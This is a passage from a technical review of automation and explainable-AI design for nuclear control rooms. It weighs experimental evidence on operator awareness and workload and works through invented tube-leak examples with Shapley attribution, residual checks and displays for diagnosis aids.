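The 2018 slides describe an earlier test of automated procedures in a simulator belonging to EDF, the French power company. Participants completed routine work more efficiently with automated procedures. The test found no effect of the degree of automation on their awareness, workload or performance after a failure. Most of them were engineers rather than licensed operators, they worked alone, and they were free to ignore the procedure system. The reported statistics are consistent with only six participants, so the test could have detected only very large effects.

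At Halden in 2009, researchers let automation take a simulated plant from a cold start to half power. Operators who had never worked with such a system stepped in when something failed. The researchers searched performance scores, observers' notes, video and interviews for moments when an operator had lost track of what the plant was doing. They found 17 probable cases, but after experts had examined these, Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that performance had not declined as they had expected. The experiment did not compare high automation with low, so it cannot show how the same operators would have performed if they had done more of the work manually.

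*Effects of Automation for Emergency Operating Procedures on Human Performance* (Qing, Liu and colleagues, 2021) describes an experiment at the Hunan Institute of Technology in China. Twenty students of nuclear engineering and related subjects, none of whom had operated a plant, dealt with a simulated steam generator tube rupture, a more severe version of the accident in the running example. Each student had three hours of training and at least three practice runs, then worked through the accident alone with three kinds of procedure in random order.

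The procedure came in three versions. The first was on paper. The electronic version showed the same pages on a screen, with links between them. The computer-based version also called up the readings and equipment needed for each step. Once in every run, the experimenter froze the screens for three minutes and asked the student what they had noticed, what it meant and what would happen next. Afterwards, the students rated their workload.

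The students' performance scores were 21.9 points higher with the computer-based procedure than with paper, and their workload was lower. However, their overall awareness score, based on the share of questions they answered correctly, was about 17 percentage points lower. They noticed less and predicted less well, but their understanding of what the readings meant hardly changed. Qing and colleagues suggest that the students watched the procedure screen and neglected the other three, and that they received information instead of looking for it.

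The researchers also suggest that the lighter workload made the students less alert, but their workload figures give little support for this. The questionnaire had six parts, including mental demand and effort, but only physical demand differed significantly between the procedures. The students may have done less searching and switching between screens without thinking any less hard.

The highest automation setting in this experiment only displayed what the student needed. It operated no equipment, and the researchers never made it fail. The experiment still shows that software can reduce awareness without making any decision, by drawing attention to one place. In the tube leak, a display that puts the pressuriser level and charging flow next to the diagnosis could keep an operator from looking at the radiation monitor on another panel. Licensed operators in a crew might avoid this problem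 because they divide the boards between them, but the experiment tested 20 students working alone, so it cannot show whether a crew would.

The most recent nuclear experiment supports a high degree of automation. In *Optimizing Human-Computer Collaboration in Nuclear Control Rooms*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) built their own scale from a decision ladder, a diagram of the steps between noticing a signal and acting on it. They then compared designs in a simulated steam generator control task. The designs they call "consensual operation" and "high automation" gave the best combined effectiveness.

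Steam generator control suits automation because the task is continuous and well defined. A combined score is less useful for choosing how to present a diagnosis, because a gain in speed can outweigh a loss of awareness. Applying this result to an AI tool would require the separate scores, including those from trials in which the automation was wrong.

### Expert signallers on the railway

Rail signalling is a useful comparison because its experts have worked for decades with automation they know is imperfect. In *Impact of Automation*, Balfe, Sharples and Wilson tested six signallers from a large London signal box, all with at least five years' experience there. The signallers worked on a training simulator of their own area with three signalling methods in daily use on British railways.

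At the lowest level of automation, the signallers set every train's route by hand. At the middle level, trains followed fixed paths unless the signaller changed them. The highest level was Automatic Route Setting, which uses the timetable to choose routes and settles conflicts between trains. Each run lasted half an hour, and halfway through the researchers announced that a busy platform had closed. The signallers rated their workload from 1 to 9 every two minutes.

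| Degree of automation | Average workload before the closure | Average workload after | Performance over the whole run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 4.40 | 5.52 | 75.2% |
| Middle | 3.31 | 4.37 | 81.8% |
| High | 1.77 | 3.69 | 84.8% |

Workload rose most sharply with Automatic Route Setting, because the signallers suddenly had to block routes and guide trains around the closed platform. Even so, it stayed lower than with the other two methods. Signallers performed significantly better with either level of automation than by hand, but the difference between the middle and high levels was too small to be reliable. A design with less automation may therefore give most of the benefit.

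With high automation, the signallers also spent more time sitting back and watching the screens, an average of about six minutes in every 15, compared with about 20 seconds when they set the routes by hand. Signalling had no validated measure of awareness, so Balfe and colleagues did not measure it, and it is unclear whether sitting back left the signallers less informed.

These results address only part of the lumberjack prediction. The closed platform was an announced change in the railway, so the signallers did not have to discover it. Automatic Route Setting could not always make the right decision during disruption, but the signallers knew its weaknesses and stopped it from using the closed section. The simulator also gave only one performance score for each run, combining the normal and disrupted periods. The experiment provides good evidence that experts can manage automation whose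 limits they know, but little evidence about how they handle errors they do not expect.

### Advice that is wrong without visibly failing

Something on the boards usually changes when an automatic controller stops, but a diagnosis aid looks the same whether it names the right fault or the wrong one. The crew must notice a wrong diagnosis from the plant's readings, so situation awareness matters even more than it did in the experiments on automated procedures. The nuclear evidence is also weakest on awareness. With more automation, awareness fell among students in Hunan and rose among licensed crews, but the rise depends on a questionnaire that may have measured something else.

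Operators can compare what the software does with a written procedure. If a computerised system skips a step, a supervisor who knows the procedure may catch it. No equivalent text lists the correct diagnosis, so the crew would have to repeat at least part of the analysis to check it. In *How do Levels of Automation in AI-Assisted Decision-Making Influence Cognitive Engagement?*, Holmberg, Riveiro and Ziemke argue that AI decision aids often unintentionally automate this analysis when they are supposed to support it. The person deciding can then become a passive supervisor who reflects less and learns less. The paper reports no test with operators, but the concern applies directly to a screen that displays a tube leak diagnosis before anyone has compared the level sensors.

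Experience will not protect a control room crew as well as it protected the signallers. A signaller sees Automatic Route Setting make decisions all day and learns where it goes wrong. Tube leaks and similar faults are rare, so outside the simulator an operator may see the aid diagnose one only a few times in a career. Most of those diagnoses could be correct, which would teach the operator nothing about the faults the aid misses.

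The evidence that automation improves routine performance is more consistent. It covers students, engineers and expert signallers, and it is reasonable to expect an accurate diagnosis aid to save a crew time. Whether the saving justifies a higher degree of automation depends on how often the aid is wrong and how much a wrong answer costs. If p is the share of answers that are right, S the minutes saved by a right answer and L the minutes lost to a wrong one, the average saving is:

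p × S − (1 − p) × L

In an invented example, a ranked list of causes saves 10 minutes when the top cause is right and loses 30 when it is wrong, because the crew starts with the wrong check. A recommended procedure saves 15 minutes when it is right but loses 180 when it is wrong, because the crew carries out several steps before anyone questions the diagnosis. If the aid is right 94 per cent of the time, the list saves an average of 7.6 minutes and the recommendation only 3.3. At 99 per cent, the recommendation saves more, 13.1 minutes compared with 9.6. The two save the same average time when the aid is right about 97 per cent of the time.

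A developer can estimate p by running the aid on recorded and simulated faults, although the estimate will be too high if the test faults resemble the training data. The developer can measure S by timing crews when the aid is right. None of the nuclear experiments described here measured L for a diagnosis aid, because none gave licensed crews a plausible but wrong diagnosis. Without L, a designer can't show that recommending a procedure is worth the extra risk. Minutes are also a poor measure of the worst cases, in which the crew adds water to a pressuriser that is already filling, or leaves a leaking steam generator in service.

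## Working out what operators need explained

A crew can catch a wrong diagnosis only by comparing it with something else, so the designer has to decide which readings and reasons to display beside it. The designer can do this by listing the judgements the operator's job requires and working out what information each one needs, rather than by showing whatever the software can report about its own calculations.

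*Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems* (Zhang, An and colleagues, 2025) reviews 100 publications on how people use explanations. It notes that researchers in explainable AI concentrated on algorithms and at first paid little attention to users, who then struggled to understand the explanations or use them. Researchers originally devised many of the methods to show AI developers how their own models worked, according to *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Automation Transparency* (Skraaning, Jamieson and Joe, 2020). Bye thinks the explanation should depend on who will use the output and what for.

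### From the operator's task to the information

Cognitive task analysis is the study of what people must notice, understand and decide to do a job. Analysts interview experienced operators, watch them in a simulator and go back over real events with them. They ask what the operator knew at each point, what else seemed possible and what would have changed the operator's mind. A procedure may include only the instruction to read the pressuriser level, but analysts also record that the operator reads it to find out whether water is leaving the primary circuit. The requirement then includes a second level sensor, because one faulty sensor can give a false reading.

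Operators need more than data on a screen, as an example from outside nuclear power shows. In a 2002 paper reprinted in the conference collection *Visualisering og grensesnitt* (Johnsen, 2011), Stephanie Guerlain, Greg Jamieson and two colleagues studied the operators of controllers that run large sections of refineries and paper mills. Their task analysis showed that the existing displays, which spread tables of numbers over several pages, did not help operators monitor the controller, diagnose its problems or adjust it. The team therefore designed a new display around those tasks.

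The Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen devised the decision ladder to map how an operator gets from a signal to an action. In the tube leak, the operator responds to an alarm by checking the boards and gathering readings. The operator uses these to identify the state of the plant, then thinks of possible causes, predicts where each would lead and chooses a procedure. Finally, the operator plans the steps and carries them out. The diagram separates what the operator knows at each point from the mental work that leads to the next.

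For each step of the ladder, a designer can ask what an operator could get wrong and what information would prevent it. Software that outputs only "tube leak" gives a conclusion but doesn't help with the steps before it. Operators don't go through every step, though. Rasmussen allowed for shortcuts, such as going straight from a familiar pattern of alarms to a procedure, and a crew that takes one will skip any information the designer provided for the steps in between.

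### Seven kinds of information

In *Cognitive-Based State Diagnosis Module for Operator Decision Support in Nuclear Power Plants* (2026), Cho and Lee of the Ulsan National Institute of Science and Technology (UNIST) in South Korea used the ladder to design a diagnosis screen. They combined the ladder with four activities from ATHEANA, an NRC method for analysing human error, and matched each activity to likely mistakes.

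An operator monitoring the boards may miss a critical alarm among many others or misjudge a faulty sensor, so Cho and Lee supply procedure entry conditions and the results of sensor checks. An operator assessing the situation may mistake one cause for another, and so needs the diagnosis and the reasons for it. When planning a response, an operator may misjudge the time available and act late, so the software can show a countdown to automatic shutdown (a trip) and a forecast of key readings. When carrying out the response, an operator may skip steps or operate controls incorrectly. Cho and Lee leave these errors to a separate response-support module.

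They derived seven kinds of information from this analysis and decided which the screen should always show and which it should show only when an operator asks. The finished layout departs from that plan in places.

| Information | What the operator learns | Planned availability | Finished screen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | Something abnormal has happened | Always | A button in the top bar lights up |
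| Result | The most likely plant state and the number of its procedure | Always | Yellow panel |
| Entry conditions | Whether readings justify starting the procedure | Always | Table of true and false |
| Candidates | Other possible states, with the AI's confidence in each | On request | Opens from the result panel |
| Reasons | Which systems and readings led to the diagnosis | On request | Coloured plant diagram, with readings on request |
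| Trip margin time | How long the plant has before an automatic shutdown | On request | Colour-coded panel, with details on request |
| Signal validation | Whether a sensor may be faulty | Details on request | Appears only if the software finds a fault |

The layout follows the order in which Cho and Lee expect an operator to reason: what state the plant is in, how urgent it is, which systems are involved and whether the evidence holds up. If the operator picks a different candidate explanation, the whole screen changes to match it. This is a strength of the design, because a supervisor who suspects a faulty sensor can examine the evidence for that explanation instead of just disputing the top-ranked one. A shared panel displays the readings and trends behind any selected item, so operators don't have to leave the screen to find them.

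Signal validation is a weaker point. A blank in that part of the panel can mean that the sensors agree, that the software hasn't checked them, or that it has missed a fault. In the invented plant, a crew that assumes the sensors agree could trust the drifting level sensor. A line stating that the software had compared three level sensors and found that they agreed would take up little room.

The screen also hides the candidates until someone selects the result, and an operator who already believes the result has little reason to select it. A button beside the result opens the matching procedure directly, so the quickest way to reach the procedure skips its entry conditions.

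Letting users choose how much information they see may bring no benefit in itself. Outside the nuclear industry, Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues found in *Adaptable Automation Transparency* that people used automation more accurately when it showed more about itself. People who could choose the amount were no more accurate than people with a fixed setting. For a diagnosis aid, this favours always displaying the few items that could reveal a wrong answer.

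Cho and Lee cover only the design and implementation of the interface. They claim in their conclusion that the design reduces cognitive load and strengthens situation awareness, but they have not tested it with operators. In future work, they plan to connect the module to a plant simulator and measure awareness, response time and diagnostic accuracy. They also worked from existing frameworks and describe no interviews with operators or observations of crews. The seven kinds of information are a reasoned starting point for a designer, who still has to find out whether crews use them and whether anything is missing.

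### Tube leak or faulty sensor?

The table below applies the seven kinds to the running example and adds a row for the next check. All values are invented. The pressuriser has three level sensors (A, B and C), and the charging controller reads sensor A. The normal level is 55 per cent, and the reactor shuts down automatically at 92 per cent. In the right-hand column, the aid has made a mistake.

| On the screen | A tube is leaking | Sensor A is reading low |
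|---|---|---|
| Alert | Charging flow above normal | Charging flow above normal |
| Result | Steam generator tube leak | Steam generator tube leak |
| Candidates | Level sensor fault; leak elsewhere | Level sensor fault; leak elsewhere |
| Reasons | Level down, charging up, radiation rising in steam generator 2 | Level down on A, charging up; radiation does not support a leak |
| Signal validation | A, B and C agree at 53% | A reads 53%; B and C read 61% and are rising |
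| Entry conditions for the leak procedure | Three of three met | Two of three met; radiation within its normal scatter |
| Time to automatic shutdown | None approaching while charging keeps up | 2 h 35 min, calculated from B and C |
| Next check | Sample from steam generator 2 | Samples from all steam generators, to rule out a leak |

The top three rows are the same for both faults, so operators could not tell the faults apart from a screen that showed only those rows. The sensor comparison helps most, especially early on, when a real leak may not have raised the radiation reading noticeably. The level in the tank that feeds the charging pumps would not help, though it looks relevant. The tank loses water in both cases because the controller is pumping more into the primary circuit either way.

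A sensor fault can corrupt the explanation that should reveal it. If the software calculated the shutdown time from sensor A, for example, it would report that no shutdown was approaching while the true level climbed. The designer therefore has to specify which sensors the calculation uses and what it does when they disagree. The same is needed for the entry conditions, two of which are met here only because sensor A is wrong.

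The reasons row also needs evidence against the diagnosis. The coloured diagram in Cho and Lee's design marks systems by how much they contributed to the diagnosis. In the faulty-sensor case, it would draw attention to the pressuriser and the charging system, where an operator would look for a leak anyway. The missing rise in radiation is more informative, but a diagram of contributions has no obvious way to show something that has not happened.

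A data scientist checking the same aid would instead want to know how much each input contributed across thousands of test cases, how often the model confuses leaks with sensor faults, whether its confidence scores match how often it is right, and whether readings from the real plant resemble the simulated training data. The answers could keep a bad model out of the control room, but most would be little use to an operator in the middle of a shift, who cannot retrain the model and has to decide about one event. Knowing how often the model confuses leaks with sensor faults would help, and operators could learn this in training.

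Zhang and colleagues list types of question that explanations can answer, which help show how the needs of data scientists and operators differ. The data scientist mostly asks how the model works. The operator asks why it diagnosed a leak, why it didn't diagnose a sensor fault, and what it would conclude if sensor A were wrong. To answer the last question, the software could repeat the diagnosis without sensor A and report whether the result changed. Developers would need to check separately whether such an answer accurately reflects what the model does.

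After an event, investigators may need the same details as a data scientist. Skraaning and colleagues separate comprehensibility, which lets operators understand and predict the automation, from traceability, which lets plant owners and regulators find out why it failed. A plant can record the model version, every input and every score for traceability without displaying them to the crew.

### Inner workings, purpose and effect

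Transparency is how far an interface shows what automation is doing, why, and with what effect on the plant. Engineers in some fields use the word for nearly the opposite. Skraaning and colleagues call the human factors meaning "seeing-into" transparency, because the automation's responsibilities, goals, inner workings and effects are visible. In "seeing-through" transparency, which comes from fields such as remote operation, the technology works so smoothly that users do not notice it and feel they are acting directly on the task.

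Bye uses the same pair of terms differently. For him, seeing-through means explaining the automation's function or use. A specification that asks for "a transparent system" could therefore lead one supplier to display everything and another to display nothing, so it is safer to state what the system should display.

The charging controller's inner workings are the equation that turns a level reading into a flow. The controller's purpose is to hold the level steady, and its effect at this moment is to add more water than usual. An operator looking for a leak needs to know the purpose and the effect, but not the equation. With machine learning, the inner workings may be unavailable anyway. Bye does not expect AI to provide them, but thinks it might be able to give the reasons and judgement behind a conclusion.

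Two fatal crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX show the danger of hiding automation from operators. The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward and higher, which made it easier for pilots to raise the nose too steeply. Boeing added software called MCAS that pushed the nose down without the pilots noticing. Before each crash, a faulty sensor gave MCAS a false angle, and it pushed the nose down when it should not have. Like the charging controller in the invented plant, MCAS responded correctly to a wrong reading. The pilots had no display of what it was doing, and Boeing had left it out of their manual and transition training.

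Skraaning and colleagues see the crashes as a warning, but they do not conclude that automation should always be visible. For example, electronic stability control in cars corrects a skid silently, and they see little reason to explain it to the driver. They also suspect that Boeing's designers may have worried about overloading pilots with indications.

They propose a middle course, "translucent" automation, which gives operators a simplified reason for what the software did without showing its full inner workings. This suits a diagnosis aid. However, they found no established method for designing such automation, and they warn that explaining only what operators need to know carries risks researchers don't yet understand. Someone has to decide in advance what the crew needs to know, and may leave out a detail the crew needs to handle a rare fault.

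### When transparency helped crews and when it did not

*Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* (Skraaning and Jamieson, 2019) reports three experiments with licensed crews in a full-scope simulator. The first two made small automatic devices around the plant more visible. These were controllers, such as the one that adjusts charging flow; interlocks, which block an action when it would be unsafe; limitations and protections, which keep readings within set values; and programs that switch groups of components on or off in order. In the third, automation took control of the plant and carried out procedures, while separate displays showed the crew what it was doing.

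Transparency appeared to improve performance in the first two experiments but not in the third. The study's abstract does not report the number of crews or the size of the effects, so designers cannot use it to estimate how much improvement to expect.

Slides by Jamieson in Johnsen's collection describe a Halden system that closely resembles the one in the third experiment. It is probably the automation that took a simulated plant from a cold start to half power in 2009. One display showed the automation's status, current step and planned activities. If something went wrong, the automation paused and held the plant steady until an operator fixed the problem and pressed "Continue". In one example, it paused because of a fault in the steam that seals the turbine.

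Operators liked the displays, which gave them a good overview, helped them predict what would happen and increased their trust in the automation. Yet their overall performance was no different from working without the automation, and they were worse at detecting problems. They complained that the automation's strategy was unclear when it paused. They had to step in at that point, so a designer would want to know what they needed explained: why the automation had stopped, what it had left unfinished and what "Continue" would do.

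The slides compare crews with and without the automation, so the poorer detection could have come from the automation, its displays or both. Skraaning and colleagues partly blame the displays, citing the 2009 experiment as a demonstration that transparency can overload operators and distract them from their main tasks.

The first two experiments differed from the third in both the kind of automation and how the displays presented it, so the reason for the different results remains uncertain. One plausible reason is that operators also learn about the plant from information about a small device. For example, an operator who sees that the charging controller has raised the flow learns something about the leak. A display of a procedure agent's plans, however, gives operators one more thing to watch and leaves them less time for the boards.

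If that is right, the safest improvement for the tube leak is to mark the controller's action next to the pressuriser level, where the operator is already looking. This change does not involve AI. The evidence is weaker for a separate panel about the aid itself. Such a panel has more in common with the displays in the third experiment, although the aid operates no equipment.

Researchers have also tested military decision aids that first show what the software intends, then add its reasoning and finally what it expects to happen. Skraaning and colleagues reviewed the results and found some improvements in task performance and trust, little consistent change in workload and only weak effects on situation awareness. They concluded that the evidence was too limited to guide design, and that nuclear developers would have to test their displays under realistic conditions.

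### The cost of reading it

Every item on the screen takes time to read, including when the diagnosis is correct. The average time an item saves is roughly:

share of diagnoses that are wrong × share of those errors the item exposes × minutes saved by catching one − minutes spent reading

Suppose again that the aid is wrong 6 per cent of the time and that following the wrong procedure delays the crew by 180 minutes. If a comparison of the level sensors exposes half of the errors and takes 20 seconds to read, it saves about 5 minutes on average. A chart of how 40 inputs contributed to the aid's output might expose another tenth of the errors. That would save 1.1 minutes on average, which is less than the two minutes the chart might take to read. These figures are invented, but a designer could measure the real ones by timing crews with and without each item.

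The calculation does not account for how much time is left before an automatic shutdown. Two minutes spent reading a chart do no harm when the shutdown is hours away, but they use up 40 per cent of the available time when it is five minutes away. The crew needs to see the trip margin before deciding how much else to read, so Cho and Lee's finished layout, which gives the margin a permanent panel, is better than their original plan to show it only on request.

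Reading also takes attention away from other displays, as may have happened to the students in Hunan. In a crew, one operator could read the explanation while the others watch the boards, but would then have to tell them the important part. "Sensor A disagrees with B and C" is far easier to say aloud than a coloured diagram is to describe.

If a tube bursts, the crew may not need the diagnosis explained, because the emergency procedures base their actions on symptoms. The screen could then show only the alert, the readings that require emergency procedures and any disagreement between the sensors that supply those readings. The possible diagnoses and the reasons for them can wait until the plant is stable.

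## Producing explanations and checking that they are true

Once a designer knows what an explanation should show operators, a developer has to produce it, often from a model made up of thousands of learned numbers. An explanation is faithful if it correctly describes how the software reached its output. Even a faithful explanation can mislead a crew, because the software may have relied on a false reading or on a coincidence in its training data. Developers therefore have to check that the explanation is faithful and that the readings and patterns the software relied on are valid in the plant.

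### Dividing the credit among signals

Feature attribution gives each input signal a share of the credit for an output. The best-known method, SHAP (Shapley additive explanations), uses a rule that the economist Lloyd Shapley devised in the 1950s for dividing a team's winnings fairly among its members. SHAP treats the signals as the members and the model's output as the winnings.

Suppose a tube is leaking and a version of the diagnosis aid reads radiation (R), pressuriser level (L) and charging flow (C). The developer runs the aid on every combination of the three signals, replacing any omitted signal with its normal value. The scores are invented.

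| Signals included | None | R | L | C | R, L | R, C | L, C | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score for a tube leak | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.95 |

Radiation adds 0.55 to the score when it is the only signal, but 0.75 when level and charging flow are already included. Its credit depends on the order in which the developer adds the signals, so the Shapley value averages over every possible order. For signal i it is:

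φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

Here n is the number of signals, S is a group of signals that does not contain i, |S| is the number of signals in S, and v(S) is the model's output when the developer includes only those signals. The sum (Σ) covers every such group, including the empty one. The exclamation mark means a factorial, so 3! is 3 × 2 × 1, and 0! is defined as 1. With three signals, the weights are 1/3 for the empty group, 1/6 for each group of one and 1/3 for the group of two.

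Radiation: (1/3 × 0.55) + (1/6 × 0.65) + (1/6 × 0.65) + (1/3 × 0.75) = 0.65

Level: (1/3 × 0.10) + (1/6 × 0.20) + (1/6 × 0.05) + (1/3 × 0.15) = 0.125

Charging flow has the same scores as level, so it also gets 0.125. The three shares add up to 0.90, which equals the rise in the score.

Each signal's share of the score depends on which reading replaces it when it is left out. If the replacement is a normal reading, a radiation monitor that has not moved gets a share of zero, so a chart of contributions doesn't show that the expected rise is missing. The developer could instead use readings from a typical leak. If level and charging flow look like a leak but radiation is normal, the score is 0.20 rather than the typical leak's 0.95, and radiation gets a share of −0.75.

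Three signals require eight runs of the model, one for each combination. The diagnosis model in *Concept of understandable diagnostic cause visualization with explainable AI*, by Shin, Kang and colleagues, uses 391 plant readings, so the number of combinations has 118 digits. SHAP software therefore estimates the shares from a sample of combinations or uses shortcuts that suit a particular type of model. Shin and colleagues use another method, layer-wise relevance propagation, which works backwards through a neural network and divides the output among the units in each layer until it reaches the inputs.

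LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) makes many random changes to the readings, runs the model on each altered set and fits a simple equation to the results. The equation approximates the model only near the current readings, and a second run may rank the less influential signals differently.

Idaho National Laboratory has used both methods in VIPER, which diagnoses faults in the pumps that send cooling water through a plant's condenser. *Demonstration and Evaluation of Explainable and Trustworthy Predictive Technology for Condition-based Maintenance* (Walker, Lin and colleagues, 2024) includes a LIME chart in which a motor current between 258.66 and 260.39 amps counted towards a diagnosis of "healthy". The laboratory's product page, *VIPER*, lists system engineers and monitoring analysts as the users, not control room operators.

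Attribution works with almost any model, so it is a good way for developers to find out what a model relies on. During an event, operators could use a short version that names the two or three signals with the largest shares and any signal that counts against the diagnosis.

### Past cases and "what if" questions

An aid can also display the past events that most resemble the present one. A message such as "similar to a simulated leak of 5 kg a minute at full power" uses terms operators already know, and they can compare the trends themselves. People who tried the first version of VIPER in 2022 wanted its reasoning to match their own, so the developers added plots of historical data comparing the present reading with earlier ones.

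The software will always find a nearest case, however different it is from the current event. If the library contains no cases of a drifting level sensor, the software will match a drifting sensor to the most similar leak. The display should therefore show how close the match is, along with any other close cases that had a different cause from the nearest one. It should also mark which cases are simulated.

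A counterfactual describes a change in the readings that would change the output. In the invented example, the aid could display "with normal radiation, the leak score would fall from 0.95 to 0.20". An operator can read this aloud so that the supervisor knows which instrument to verify first. It also shows that the aid depends heavily on radiation and will probably miss a leak too small to raise that reading. The developer has to exclude combinations of readings that could not occur together. For example, a low level with no change in charging flow would mean that the controller had also failed.

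*An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (Luckcuck, Taylor and Farrell, 2022) proposes a design that lets robots in nuclear waste stores explain why they chose one action over another. If a robot goes to waypoint C instead of waypoint B, its software can trace the decision to an obstacle it recorded and a rule against collisions. An inspector could also tell the software to rehearse a forbidden move and report which rule prevents it. The software can give these explanations because it chooses plans by explicit logic. A neural network keeps no record of why it produced an output, so a developer can only test how the output changes when the input readings are altered.

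### Models simple enough to read

Some models need no separate explanation. A decision tree reaches its answer through a series of questions, such as whether the level sensors agree and whether radiation is above a set value. Operators could check the same questions on the boards, and the explanation is faithful because it is the model itself. The tree has to stay small, because a crew could follow three questions during an event but probably not 20.

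Developers often expect a readable model to be less accurate. Walker, Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence Technology for Predictive Maintenance*, tested this with data from the Salem nuclear plant in New Jersey, where grass and debris from the Delaware River can block the condenser. The data included 220,702 sets of readings, about a fifth of them from periods of blockage. They trained six kinds of model on readings from some of the pumps and tested them on readings from others. The table shows recall, the share of blockages that a model detects.

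| Model | Equal numbers of healthy and blocked examples | Five healthy examples for each blocked one |
|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 0.98 | 0.00 |
| Neural network | 0.97 | 0.82 |
| XGBoost (many trees combined) | 0.97 | 0.80 |
| Gaussian Bayes (simple probabilities) | 0.94 | 0.63 |
| Linear classifier (a weighted sum) | 0.88 | 0.37 |
| Nearest past cases | 0.81 | 0.48 |

A decision tree caught as many blockages as a neural network when the data had equal numbers of blocked and healthy examples, but it labelled everything healthy when there were five times as many healthy ones. The developers of a tube leak aid could balance their simulated examples, so they should try a readable model first. They would also need to measure false alarms, because recall is only the share of real leaks detected, and a model that reports leaks too readily would still score well on it.

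### Diagnosis from physical laws

PRO-AID, the Argonne National Laboratory software that resembles the invented aid, detects faults using equations that describe healthy equipment, rather than by learning from examples of faults. Dave, Nguyen and Vilim (2024) explain in *Integrating LLMs for Explainable Fault Diagnosis in Complex Systems* that engineers first write equations for the conservation of mass, energy and momentum, then fit the remaining parameters to plant data. The software uses live readings to calculate the difference between the two sides of each equation, called the residual. If a residual is clearly not zero, at least one sensor or piece of equipment in that equation has a fault, and the pattern of residuals across several equations narrows down which one.

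In the invented plant, water enters the primary circuit as charging flow and leaves through letdown, a pipe that carries it away for cleaning. Suppose charging exceeds letdown by 10 kg a minute. If level sensors B and C show the stored water rising by 10 kg a minute, no water is missing and sensor A is probably wrong. If the level is steady, 10 kg a minute is leaving by some other route.

| Check | A tube is leaking | Sensor A is reading low |
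|---|---|---|
| Do A and B agree? | Yes | No |
| Do B and C agree? | Yes | Yes |
| Does the water balance, using B? | No | Yes |

The balance cannot show where the water is going, so the crew still needs the radiation reading to tell a tube leak from a leak elsewhere. A real equation would also have to allow for temperature, because water expands as it warms, which raises the level even when no water is added.

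Dave and colleagues demonstrated PRO-AID on a loop that purifies liquid sodium at Argonne. Operators added 10 °C to one temperature sensor's output. About a minute later, five residuals became active, and only a fault in that sensor fitted the pattern. The delay occurred because PRO-AID first had to distinguish the change from measurement noise. A small tube leak might stay within the noise for much longer.

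This kind of diagnosis suits a control room because operators understand balances of water and heat and can check the equation against the instruments. However, it covers only equipment that engineers have modelled, and it needs enough sensors for each equation. PRO-AID can calculate a missing reading from others, but an error in any of those readings will also affect the calculated value. The Argonne demonstration involved only one fault, so it does not show how often PRO-AID would be right in a power plant.

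### Putting the diagnosis into words

PRO-AID outputs codes for faults, residuals and sensors. Dave and colleagues connected it to GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI, to turn the codes into sentences. An intermediate program, the symbolic engine, supplies GPT-4 with the diagnosis, the equations behind it and statistics on recent readings. When the researchers asked why PRO-AID had ruled out the other faults, GPT-4 produced the correct explanation, that those faults would have activated different residuals.

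According to an Argonne press release quoted by Enlit World, the symbolic engine "acts to eliminate hallucinations", the false statements that language models can produce. Four sample answers about one fault are not enough to support that claim, and two of them raise doubts about the wording. GPT-4 described both the faulty temperature sensor and a healthy one as having a rising average, growing scatter and falling spectral entropy, a measure of how evenly a signal's variation is spread across frequencies. It concluded that the first might have a fault and the second was normal. Both conclusions were right, but it gave mostly the same reasons for each. The useful difference was that the faulty sensor's readings had changed suddenly.

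Developers can test the wording separately from the diagnosis. A program can compare every sensor name, number and fault in the text with PRO-AID's data and block any sentence that does not match. For the main diagnosis, a fixed sentence with blanks for the fault and the sensors would be even safer. *Complex System Diagnostics Using a Knowledge Graph-Informed and Large Language Model-Enhanced Framework* (2025) describes a related approach for a plant's auxiliary feedwater system, in which a knowledge graph (a map of how components and functions depend on each other) guides the language model's reasoning.

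VIPER also uses language models to explain its results, and the published examples contain errors. In describing a VIPER screen, one model invented a panel and placed the peak of a graph at 12 when it was at about 14. It expanded DT, which stands for differential temperature, as "decision tree" in one answer and "digital thermometer" in another. VIPER shades each sentence of an answer by how well reference documents support it. The scoring method behind the shading was only about 70 per cent accurate when Walker and colleagues compared it with human judgements, so an operator could see a false sentence shaded as well supported.

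### How a convincing explanation can be wrong

When sensors move together, the way credit is divided between them can mean little. Suppose the invented aid has two radiation monitors that always agree, and it responds the same way whether it reads one or both. The Shapley formula gives each monitor 0.31, whereas a single monitor got 0.65. Each monitor now looks less than half as important, although the plant and the diagnosis are unchanged. If the developer retrained the aid, it might use only one monitor, which would then get all the credit.

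The developer can reveal the problem by removing signals in groups as well as one at a time. Without one radiation monitor the score stays at 0.95, which could suggest that radiation hardly matters, but without both it falls to 0.20. The display should give related sensors a single combined share. The developer should also retrain the aid several times and discard any ranking that keeps changing.

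Attribution also describes the model, not the plant. VIPER runs three models, and Walker and colleagues published four test cases with known causes. In one, a pump had a damaged diffuser, and two of the models diagnosed it correctly for different reasons. One relied most on the temperature of a motor bearing. The other was influenced most by the temperature difference in the cooling water, even though that signal counted against its diagnosis. In another case, the condenser was blocked and only one model diagnosed it correctly, but the same temperature difference was the most important signal for all three. An analyst who looked only at that signal could not have told the correct diagnosis from the two wrong ones.

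A plausible story can make such a ranking look better than it is. Najar and Wang (2024), in *Enhancing Nuclear Power Plant Safety and Reliability*, trained neural networks on 44,639 sets of simulated readings from accidents in which a pipe breaks and the reactor loses coolant. From ten inputs, the networks classify the break as small, medium or large and predict the highest temperature of the metal tubes around the fuel. The more accurate design classified 96.96 per cent of the test readings correctly. Najar and Wang preferred a simpler one that classified 93.90 per cent correctly and whose temperature predictions were off by 8.22 °C on average. They do not say whether the test readings came from separate simulated accidents. If they did not, the training data included readings nearly identical to the test readings, and the scores are too high.

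SHAP ranked steam generator pressure as the most important input for both tasks. Najar and Wang say this makes engineering sense because a loss of coolant reduces the heat removed through the steam generator, which raises its pressure. But less heat reaching a steam generator would, by itself, lower the pressure. The pressure is more likely to rise because the turbine valves close when the reactor shuts down, and a shutdown happens in many events without a broken pipe. The ranking may describe the networks correctly, but it does not confirm Najar and Wang's physical explanation.

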